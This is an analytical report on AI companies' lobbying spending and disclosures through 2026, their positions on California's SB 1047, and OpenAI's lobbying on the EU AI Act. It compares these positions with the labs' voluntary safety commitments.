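The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic up to the second quarter of 2026 are the companies' own totals. Anthropic's are listed on Legilist, a site that republishes the federal registry. The other three companies are included for scale, and their figures come from Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026) and similar reports based on the registry. Meta's figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is its annual total minus the first three quarters.

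Anthropic reported spending $100,000 on lobbying in its first quarter as a registered lobbying organization and $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI started earlier, but its spending grew more slowly. Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2025, fell slightly behind at the end of that year and has led clearly since. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

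That growth is not a good measure of Anthropic's campaign for safety laws, because much of the money probably went on the company's immediate problems with the government. A lab with no interest in regulation would have had the same reasons to spend it. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and its report listed Defense Department procurement and "acceptable use policy". In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline while it negotiated. Some of this spending bears on safety, since a lab that limits military use of its models is defending a restriction of its own.

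Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter, nearly twice as much as the two labs combined. Its lobbyists also covered online child safety, privacy and energy, so the total is a poor guide to what Meta spent on frontier AI. Google's total depends on the counting method. Axios reported $3.57 million for Google in the second quarter, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reported $5.3 million for its parent, Alphabet. One likely reason for the difference is that Google has lobbied through several legal entities, three of which Bloomberg Government combines in its analysis.

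Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 people lobbying for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, including those at outside firms. Alphabet had 111 of them and Meta had 86. In the first quarter, the total was 307 and Alphabet had 88, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

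The labs' in-house teams are much smaller. Anthropic listed seven lobbyists in its report for the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI listed four for the last quarter of 2025. But these reports don't list everyone on the companies' government affairs teams. OpenAI's team had 35 people in 2024. Some worked abroad, and others may have spent too little time on federal lobbying to qualify as lobbyists. The company also had 15 outside lobbyists that year, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. Neither Lehane nor Amodei is on his company's list, although both argue for their companies' policies in public.

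### Why the third-quarter totals do not match

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But the three companies' own second-quarter totals add up to only $4.42 million, the figure given in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

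The most likely explanation for the $1.7 million gap is that POGO added the reports of outside firms. Other totals for Anthropic's spending seem to include them too. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.1 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, when Anthropic reported $840,000, and names several firms that Anthropic had paid. Legis1 added $1.02 million in fees to outside firms to Anthropic's in-house spending, for a total of $4.94 million since 2023. The Revolving Door Project lists the $330,000 that OpenAI paid four firms in the first quarter of 2026 separately from the company's $1.02 million.

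The known fees explain only part of the gap. If the two labs' outside firms earned about as much in the spring of 2026 as in those earlier quarters, their fees would account for roughly $600,000 of it. Fees to Nvidia's firms would have to account for most of the rest, unless the labs had hired much more outside help. Nvidia does pay outside lobbyists, including the Vogel Group and BGR Group, but this explanation of the gap is an inference.

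Adding the firms' reports to a lab's own can also overstate spending by counting the same money twice. The Act requires a company to estimate its total lobbying expenses, which would normally include what it pays outside firms. POGO's growth rate is therefore more useful than its total, assuming it counted every quarter the same way. If the three companies' own totals also grew by 23 percent, they came to about $5.4 million in the third quarter. Fourth-quarter reports are due in January 2027.

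### Two reports, line by line

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 of lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2025 across three issue areas: the computer industry, copyright, and science and technology. The one-line entries for these areas cover five topics in total (artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, and privacy) and name no bills. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the Labor Department, but no entry mentions jobs.

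Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the second quarter of 2026, covers seven issue areas and gives much more detail. It lists 25 entries under the computer industry and repeats all of them under science and technology, so counting mentions across the whole document would overstate the amount of lobbying. The table sorts those 25 entries by subject, beside OpenAI's five topics.

| Subject | OpenAI, Q4 2025 | Anthropic, Q2 2026 |
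|---|---|---|
| AI rules and oversight | "Artificial intelligence", with no detail | AI legislation, regulations and standards; AI oversight |
| Security of AI and infrastructure | Cybersecurity | AI reliability and cybersecurity; the AI National Security Safeguards Act; a bill on threats to critical infrastructure |
| Children | None | GUARD Act and KIDS Act |
| Chips, export controls and distillation | None | Six entries, including the AI Diffusion Rule and the Chip Security Act |
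| Defense and procurement | None | Five entries, including procurement rules, the annual defense bill and two bills on military AI |
| Data centers and energy | Cloud computing and infrastructure | AI energy infrastructure |
| Jobs and the economy | None | Four entries, including three bills |
| Health care and research funding | None | AI in health care; the federal budget |
| Copyright | Copyright | None |
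| Privacy | Privacy | None |

Safety rules for frontier models take up little of either list. The largest group of entries in Anthropic's list concerns chips, export controls and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Only two entries cover AI rules in general, and the word "safety" appears only in a reference to children online. Axios's summary of the report listed "AI safety standards" among the company's main subjects, but Anthropic's own phrase was the broader "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". That heading would cover both the safety laws Anthropic has publicly supported and a bill it wanted to stop.

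The entries on chips and distillation are hard to assign to one account. Anthropic argues for chip controls on national security grounds, which fits the extension account if preventing misuse of powerful models is part of its safety mission. But the controls also burden its Chinese competitors, as the capture account would predict. To choose between the two accounts, a reader would need to know which provisions Anthropic's lobbyists asked for.

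The brevity of OpenAI's disclosures matters more, because it leaves outsiders nothing to look up. The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI had written to the Trump administration in favor of federal preemption, which means overriding state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the White House that quarter, but the company's lobbying report does not contain the word "preemption", and an outsider cannot tell from it whether they discussed the order.

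The reports of OpenAI's outside lobbyists include some of what OpenAI's own reports omit. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from one such engagement: one on AI research and accountability, one on deceptive AI content in elections, one on managing AI risk in federal agencies, and Senator Martin Heinrich's CREATE AI Act. One of the lobbyists, Tony Samp, had been a senior policy adviser to Heinrich. Akin Gump's lobbying subjects in early 2026 included AI regulation, data centers and workforce development. Anyone who reads only OpenAI's own reports would therefore underestimate how much of its lobbying concerned AI legislation.

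### State lobbying, trade groups and safety budgets

The safety bills that labs fought over in 2024 and 2025 were mostly state bills, and states have their own disclosure systems. The Revolving Door Project collected OpenAI's state filings. In California, OpenAI paid DeVeau Burr Group $107,750 in 2024 for lobbying on subjects that included SB 1047, and $151,250 in 2025 for subjects that included SB 53. In New York, it paid Bolton-St. Johns $137,500 in 2025 for work that included the RAISE Act. It spent more in Texas, between $898,880 and $1.69 million over 2025 and 2026, a wide range because the amounts come from compensation bands.

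These payments are small compared with OpenAI's federal spending, but they relate more directly to safety commitments. A lab can spend most of its federal lobbying budget on copyright and infrastructure while its lobbyists in Sacramento oppose a bill that would make its safety framework a legal requirement. Anyone who tests the override account using only federal reports would miss the lobbying on that bill.

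Labs also lobby through trade associations. OpenAI is a member of TechNet and a partner of the Chamber of Progress, both of which lobbied against AB 1064, a California bill to restrict children's access to AI chatbots. Newsom vetoed it. TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. An association's position doesn't prove what any one member wanted, and its lobbying report doesn't show which members pressed for what. A lab can therefore stay publicly neutral on a bill and still help pay for the campaign against it.

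Some paid influence doesn't appear in lobbying disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners advises TurbineOne, an AI defense company, on its messaging. Because the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, nobody has to disclose the fees for this work.

Industry-wide totals can overstate spending on AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government calculated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. But a firm reports one sum for all its work for a client, so when a report lists both AI and taxes, the total may include the fees for both. The total also excludes companies' reports on their in-house lobbying, which are the main source on frontier labs. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on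 AI at least once in 2025, including lobbyists for health care companies and defense contractors.

Federal lobbying disclosures leave out lobbying in Brussels, which belongs in the EU's own register, and super PACs, which report to the Federal Election Commission. The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in super PAC money for the 2026 midterms, over twelve times the $14.6 million that the two labs reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to June 2026.

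Safety teams have no equivalent of the lobbying report, because US law does not require a lab to disclose what it spends on safety research or how many people do it. The nearest public number for OpenAI is its entire research and development budget, which was $19.18 billion in 2025 according to audited documents described in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). The company's federal lobbying that year cost about 0.016 percent as much. But most research and development at a frontier lab goes into building more capable models, so the comparison does not show whether OpenAI spent more on lobbyists or on safety researchers. Knowing the safety budget would not settle the question that divides the four accounts either, since a single call from a chief executive to a governor costs almost nothing and may matter more than a year of registered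 lobbying.

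## SB 1047: company letters, staff letters and existing commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic sent lawmakers public letters about SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models. Unlike lobbying reports, these letters show which side each company took. Current and former employees of the labs also wrote letters. Comparing all the letters with the labs' existing safety commitments shows how far the companies opposed legal requirements to do what they had already promised.

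### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which included models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by further training a covered model, if that training passed a lower computing threshold and cost more than $10 million.

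The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on that scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

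Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state attorney general on request. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

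The bill also required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they reported violations to the state, or if they reported a dangerous model when their employer had broken no law.

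The attorney general could sue a developer for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could ask a court to stop any violation, even one that had harmed nobody. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies.

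In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee weakened the bill by removing a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) credits Anthropic with suggesting the second change. The article says the state would now have to wait for a catastrophe before suing, but the final text allowed it to sue over ordinary property damage. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate gave final approval on August 29.

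### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI took no public position until mid-August, when a spokeswoman criticized the bill in the New York Times, according to The Nation (2024). On August 21, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter of opposition signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer.

Kwon mainly argued that frontier models are a matter for the federal government. The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the people who understand those risks work for federal agencies. Competition among states for the same few experts, he wrote, would spread them too thin. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

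Senator Scott Wiener's office published *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) the same day. In it, Wiener said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. Kwon objected to the attorney general and a new state board overseeing protocols that cover weapons risks, but this objection was about who would enforce the bill's duties. He did not claim that testing, shutdown or audits were unworkable, and he wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely.

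OpenAI's argument for federal regulation would be stronger if the company had backed a federal version of SB 1047's duties. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources and one funded AI education. None of these would require a lab to test a model. SB 1047 also left room for Congress, because it did not apply where federal law preempted it and it required developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. Dario Amodei, writing on the same day as Kwon, also expected Congress not to act in time.

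The claim that companies would leave California was even weaker. Wiener pointed out that the bill covered companies that did business in the state, wherever they were headquartered, and that the tech industry had made the same prediction about California's privacy law.

Google and Meta opposed the bill in harsher terms. Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and modify. He had some grounds for this, because before releasing a model, Meta would have had to consider the risk from versions that other people modified cheaply, including by removing its safeguards. Kwon raised no such problem for OpenAI. Meta would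 not have had to recall downloaded copies, because the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control.

Trade groups criticized duties that Kwon did not. A coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, criticized the "kill switch" and customer-identification rules, and compared the bill to holding engine makers liable for the cars that other people build. TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic according to The Nation, also opposed the bill. Anthropic was therefore negotiating over the bill while it belonged to an association that wanted to defeat it.

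Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. On August 26 he posted on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a safety framework. OpenAI had published one and opposed the bill, so making more detailed promises did not make a lab more willing to see them enforced. Musk's support is weak evidence of how much xAI cared about safety, because he was suing OpenAI at the time and a law that burdened the leading labs might have helped a newer one.

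### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

In the first of its two letters, dated July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, signed the letter.

Dempsey argued that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. He thought the bill's protocols were similar in spirit to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and he called them a reasonable burden for any company that could spend $100 million on a model. But he objected to state officials deciding what a good protocol contains. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own policy, and that its first use on a product still exposed many ambiguities. He thought an agency that had never built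 a frontier model might enforce the wrong practices.

He proposed deterrence instead. Companies would write and publish their own protocols, and the state would punish those that lied about them. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. The table compares the main requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
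| Limit state action before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Mostly adopted, but the attorney general could still seek a court order over any violation |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in liability | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but a state agency and a new nine-member board took over some of its work |
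| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove customer checks by computing providers | Rejected |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Rejected |

Anthropic's second letter, which Amodei sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version the company had asked for (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei wrote that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He was still worried that the attorney general might overreach in seeking court orders, and that state rules for auditors might distract them from safety. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. The next day, Silicon Republic mistakenly listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents.

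Some people who wanted a strong law accused Anthropic of weakening it. Their best argument is that a company can't pay for a harm much larger than itself. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $500 million of expected damage, so society should want it. But a company worth $50 billion can lose at most that much, so the safeguard saves the company only $50 million on average, and the company will leave it out. A rule that applies before any harm does not have this problem. Dempsey counted it as an advantage of deterrence that skeptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but in a catastrophe most of the harm would fall on other people.

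Anthropic replied that a bad rule can also do harm. If nobody yet knows which tests work, a regulator that enforces particular ones may lock the whole industry into poor practice. In his August letter, Amodei also conceded that publishing protocols would not be enough, because a company could publish a weak one and face only public disapproval. He wanted liability or some other hard incentive as well.

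The accusation accurately describes the requests, since Anthropic openly asked for less enforcement before harm. Whether this would have made the public less safe depends on how well California could have set standards in 2024, and Anthropic had a reasonable case that the state could not have set them well. But that case rests on the immaturity of the science, which is no reason to give contractors less protection than employees or to allow 15 days to report an incident. Dempsey defended these requests by arguing that broad whistleblower rules could lead to leaks of company secrets and that a 72-hour deadline would distract people handling an emergency. Any large company might have made those arguments. SB 53 later adopted the 15-day period, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

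Dempsey had also predicted that a slimmer bill would attract more support. But OpenAI sent its letter of opposition after the amendments, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote on August 19 that the amended bill was improved but still had "substantial problems". The concessions seem to have won over few critics besides Anthropic.

This episode modestly supports the extension account of lobbying described earlier, in which a lab tries to turn its commitments into law. Anthropic ended up favoring, with reservations, a bill that kept three duties it had asked legislators to drop or relax. A lab that wanted only rules it already met would have had less reason to favor that bill.

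### The bill's duties beside the labs' promises

Besides addressing the lack of detail in OpenAI's letter, Wiener replied that the bill asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", namely testing their models for catastrophic risk. The table compares each of the bill's main duties with the closest promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the Seoul commitments or the 2023 White House commitments. The last two columns give what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about each duty.

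| Duty in the final bill | Nearest existing promise | OpenAI's letter | Anthropic's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety protocol | Seoul: publish a safety framework. OpenAI already had one. | No objection to protocols, but to state oversight of those on weapons risks | Supported, if companies chose the contents |
| Test for critical harm before release | OpenAI: test and score models for dangerous capabilities. White House: test models with staff and outsiders. | Not mentioned | Supported testing, but not a demand for fully repeatable tests |
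| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | OpenAI: release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. Seoul: do not develop or deploy a model without sufficient safeguards. | Not mentioned | Wanted the state to act before harm only if the danger was imminent |
| Be able to shut the model down | Promises to halt development or deployment, but none to build a shutdown system | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
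| Hire an outside auditor every year | OpenAI: outside audits of its test results, as often as the company decides | Not mentioned | Open to auditors, but worried about state rules for them |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | White House: share information about risks with governments, with no deadline | Not mentioned | Asked for 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers | None | Not mentioned | Asked for narrower protection |
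| Identify large computing customers | None | Not mentioned | Asked for removal |
| Face penalties and court orders | None | Objected to state enforcement | Wanted liability mainly after a catastrophe |

Wiener's sentence made a claim only about testing, and he was right. The labs had also promised protocols and limits on release. The Seoul promise was stricter than his bill in one respect, because it covered developing a dangerous model as well as deploying one. SB 1047 would have let a company train and evaluate a model too dangerous to release, as long as it kept the model out of use.

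His description fits the rest of the bill less well. The halting conditions METR found in safety frameworks do not commit a lab to building a system that can stop every copy of a model under its control. The reporting deadline and the whistleblower rules went further than anything the labs had promised. The Markup reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about whistleblowers even in their long letters. The companies objected mainly to testing and other safety provisions, which were closest to what they had already promised.

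### A voluntary promise and a legal duty

A company can keep a promise and still reasonably oppose a law that would enforce it. If it finds a test useless, it can drop the test from its own framework the same week, but only a legislature can change a statute. A law also adds costs unrelated to safety, such as defending a lawsuit after an accident that no test would have caught. Under SB 1047, a judge or jury would have decided afterwards whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", partly by comparing its protocol with those of its rivals. A careful company could dread that, and might also worry that other states would each pass their own version.

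But a company that is free to change a promise can also do so for bad reasons. Wiener told a legislative hearing that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what profit pressures they will face. Amodei pointed out that, even under the same managers, nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its protocol or its test results. A lab that intends to keep its word loses little from a rule against lying about it. The defense is therefore a much better argument against liability for accidents than against the duties to publish and tell the truth, and an opponent who relied on it should at least have accepted those duties.

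Safety commitments that outsiders never hear about may have the weakest safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that in 2022 Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that OpenAI's safety procedures required. According to The Markup, he told reporters that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because the model was GPT-4, and outside estimates put its training well below the bill's computing threshold. The whistleblower rules did cover smaller models, but only those that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. His example supports enforcing safety procedures in general more than it supports this bill.

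Kwon did not use the defense that OpenAI would carry out the duties voluntarily and objected only to liability. Instead, he cited the unenforceable White House commitments as a sign that federal efforts were working. His letter is a clear case of divergence because OpenAI had set itself a limit on the risk of the models it would release, but neither the bill it opposed nor the bills it endorsed would have legally required it to observe one.

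### Employees who backed the bill

Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, answered Kwon the next day in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly, and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by its lobbying. They argued that OpenAI and other developers had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements in the White House and Seoul commitments, and that the bill mainly differed in making companies show they were keeping their word. They noted that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, and contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns and then accepted much of the result, though they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic requested.

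An OpenAI spokesperson rejected what they called a "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", Digital Trends reported, and the company again argued for federal rules. The response did not address Saunders and Kokotajlo's claim that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required. The two were also in dispute with OpenAI, including over an exit agreement that they said threatened departing staff with the loss of millions of dollars in equity if they criticized the company. But anyone can check their claim against the published commitments, whatever their motives.

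Current employees joined the debate on September 9, after the bill had reached Newsom's desk. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for these risks and adopt reasonable safeguards. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI; and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal.

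Kwon sent OpenAI's staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wanted to, Lapowsky reported. The company therefore knew that some employees disagreed with it and let them say so publicly, while it kept urging Newsom to veto the bill. A former employee told Lapowsky that some longtime staff had considered SB 1047 fairly light-touch and were surprised that the company opposed it. The former employee thought the policy team had "gone too far off leash" and was attacking bills that people inside the company supported.

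This is better evidence for the override account, in which lobbyists prevail over safety staff, than a complaint from someone who has already left. Some researchers held a position, the executive who signed the company's letter knew about it before the governor decided, and the company went on opposing the bill. But the statement came almost three weeks after Kwon's letter and does not show whether anyone had consulted safety staff before he sent it. Its roughly 120 signatories, some of them former employees, were also a small fraction of the workforce at four large companies. The disagreement extended to Anthropic, whose signatories backed the bill more firmly than Amodei had.

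It is also uncertain whether the policy team was in charge. Kwon, a top executive, signed OpenAI's letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed the one that set out its final view. Chris Lehane is an obvious candidate for having led OpenAI's opposition because he took over global policy in the month it became public, but OpenAI said it opposed the bill before he formally took the role. Kwon's letter mentions several months of discussions with Wiener's staff, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement but does not prove it, because a company can discuss a bill for months before deciding to oppose it.

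### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his veto message, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialized systems might be dangerous too. He also argued that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's basic functions and did not account for whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

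Newsom and Kwon gave different reasons for opposing the bill. Kwon wanted the state to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government, while Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. A law that met Newsom's objection might have reached far more companies. His veto message is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's letter persuaded him. He may also have had reasons he did not give. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged a veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had also publicly opposed the bill.

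In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the labs' commitments admirable but unenforceable. He added that the debate had forced the major labs to be specific about what protections they could offer through policy. Anthropic had been specific in its list of amendments, but OpenAI had not told California which safety duties it would accept.

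## Lobbying on the EU AI Act and its code of practice

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 in an open letter, but it first lobbied in Brussels privately. TIME obtained records of that lobbying from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They show what OpenAI asked for in the months before Sam Altman began publicly calling for regulation.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each worked on amendments. The proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, left most alone, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models were hard to place in this scheme because one customer might use a model to write advertisements and another to rank job candidates. If legislators classed the model itself as high-risk, its developer would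 carry the duties. Otherwise they would fall mainly on the company that built the hiring tool. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied for the second arrangement.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees feared "overregulation" but did not say what good regulation would look like.

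In September OpenAI answered that question in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. The company argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The table compares OpenAI's four main requests with Perrigo's description of the text that the Parliament approved on June 14, 2023.

| Subject | OpenAI's request in September 2022 | Parliament's text in June 2023 |
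|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | Exempt providers that rule out high-risk uses, regularly assess misuse and take reasonable steps against it | No wording that treats these systems as inherently high-risk, but a shorter list of duties for "foundation models" |
| Text and images that pass as human-made | Drop an amendment that would class systems producing them as high-risk, and rely on the Act's labeling rules | The amendment is gone |
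| Safety updates | Do not require a new official assessment each time a provider changes a system to make it safer | Perrigo does not trace this request |
| Hiring and education | Cover systems that make or materially affect decisions, not those that help draft job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that only assist human decisions or do not materially affect them |

OpenAI had a good argument for its first request. A draft from the French government, which then chaired the Council, exempted providers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to think customers might misuse the system. OpenAI pointed out that a company could keep the exemption by never looking for misuse, and proposed an alternative that rewarded companies for looking. But OpenAI also told officials that it already reviewed possible misuse and had protections in place,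 so its proposed conditions would have required little more of it than what it said it was already doing.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up OpenAI's paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that the company boasted of its safety measures but rejected proposals to make them a legal minimum. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI offered to put misuse assessments into the law, but it offered them as a way to avoid the high-risk duties, which included transparency, traceability and human oversight.

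Not all of OpenAI's requests would have narrowed the law. The company agreed that a system used as a main input to hiring decisions should count as high-risk, and it wanted a fast procedure for adding high-risk uses to the list and removing harmless ones. The paper proposed no new duties for the most powerful models.

### What Altman said in public in May 2023

Altman did propose such a duty eight months later. On May 16, 2023, he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards.

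On May 24, 2023, in London, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that his main complaint was that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. He did not think the law was inherently flawed, and he said he would prefer something between the traditional European and American approaches. The same day he told Reuters that the draft would be "overregulating" but that he had heard legislators were going to pull it back. Two days later, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

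OpenAI's private and public positions on the high-risk category matched. Altman told reporters in London much the same thing his staff had told officials in Brussels, and TIME's documents added the detailed wording that the company wanted. That wording diverged from his Senate testimony. He asked for a regulator that could shut a company out of the market in Washington, where no bill was close to passing, while OpenAI asked for exemptions in Brussels, where a bill was well advanced.

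Two facts weaken the charge. The white paper came before the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, and a company might reasonably want stricter rules after seeing what its newer models could do. OpenAI also told Perrigo that it had supported the Parliament's late decision to create a separate category for foundation models. That category carried real obligations to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose the use of copyrighted training data, though these were far lighter than a license requirement.

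### Why a matching amendment does not prove influence

After reading OpenAI's white paper for TIME, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said, "They got what they asked for." Three of the paper's four requests correspond to changes in the Parliament's text. OpenAI's influence is one of several possible explanations.

The US government made the same case as OpenAI. In October 2022 it sent European officials a paper, which Open Future published in *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). The paper argued that applying the high-risk duties to every provider of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", partly because providers may not know how customers use their systems. Google and Microsoft had been lobbying along similar lines.

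Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent the white paper to the Commission and the Council, but the text that changed was the Parliament's. This also makes it harder to attribute the change to the white paper. The company may have lobbied members of the Parliament separately, or officials may have passed the argument on, but the documents do not establish either.

ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise in 2023, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. Legislators who had just seen a chatbot reach an estimated 100 million users had their own reasons to stop arguing over the old categories and write a new one. Better evidence of the paper's influence would be an official saying that it had changed the draft, or distinctive phrases from it in the law.

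An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that policymakers had asked for an overview of how the company deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that its comments on the draft drew on that experience. The request explains why OpenAI wrote to them, but not why it asked for exemptions. It is also an example of policymakers depending on company expertise, as the capture account describes.

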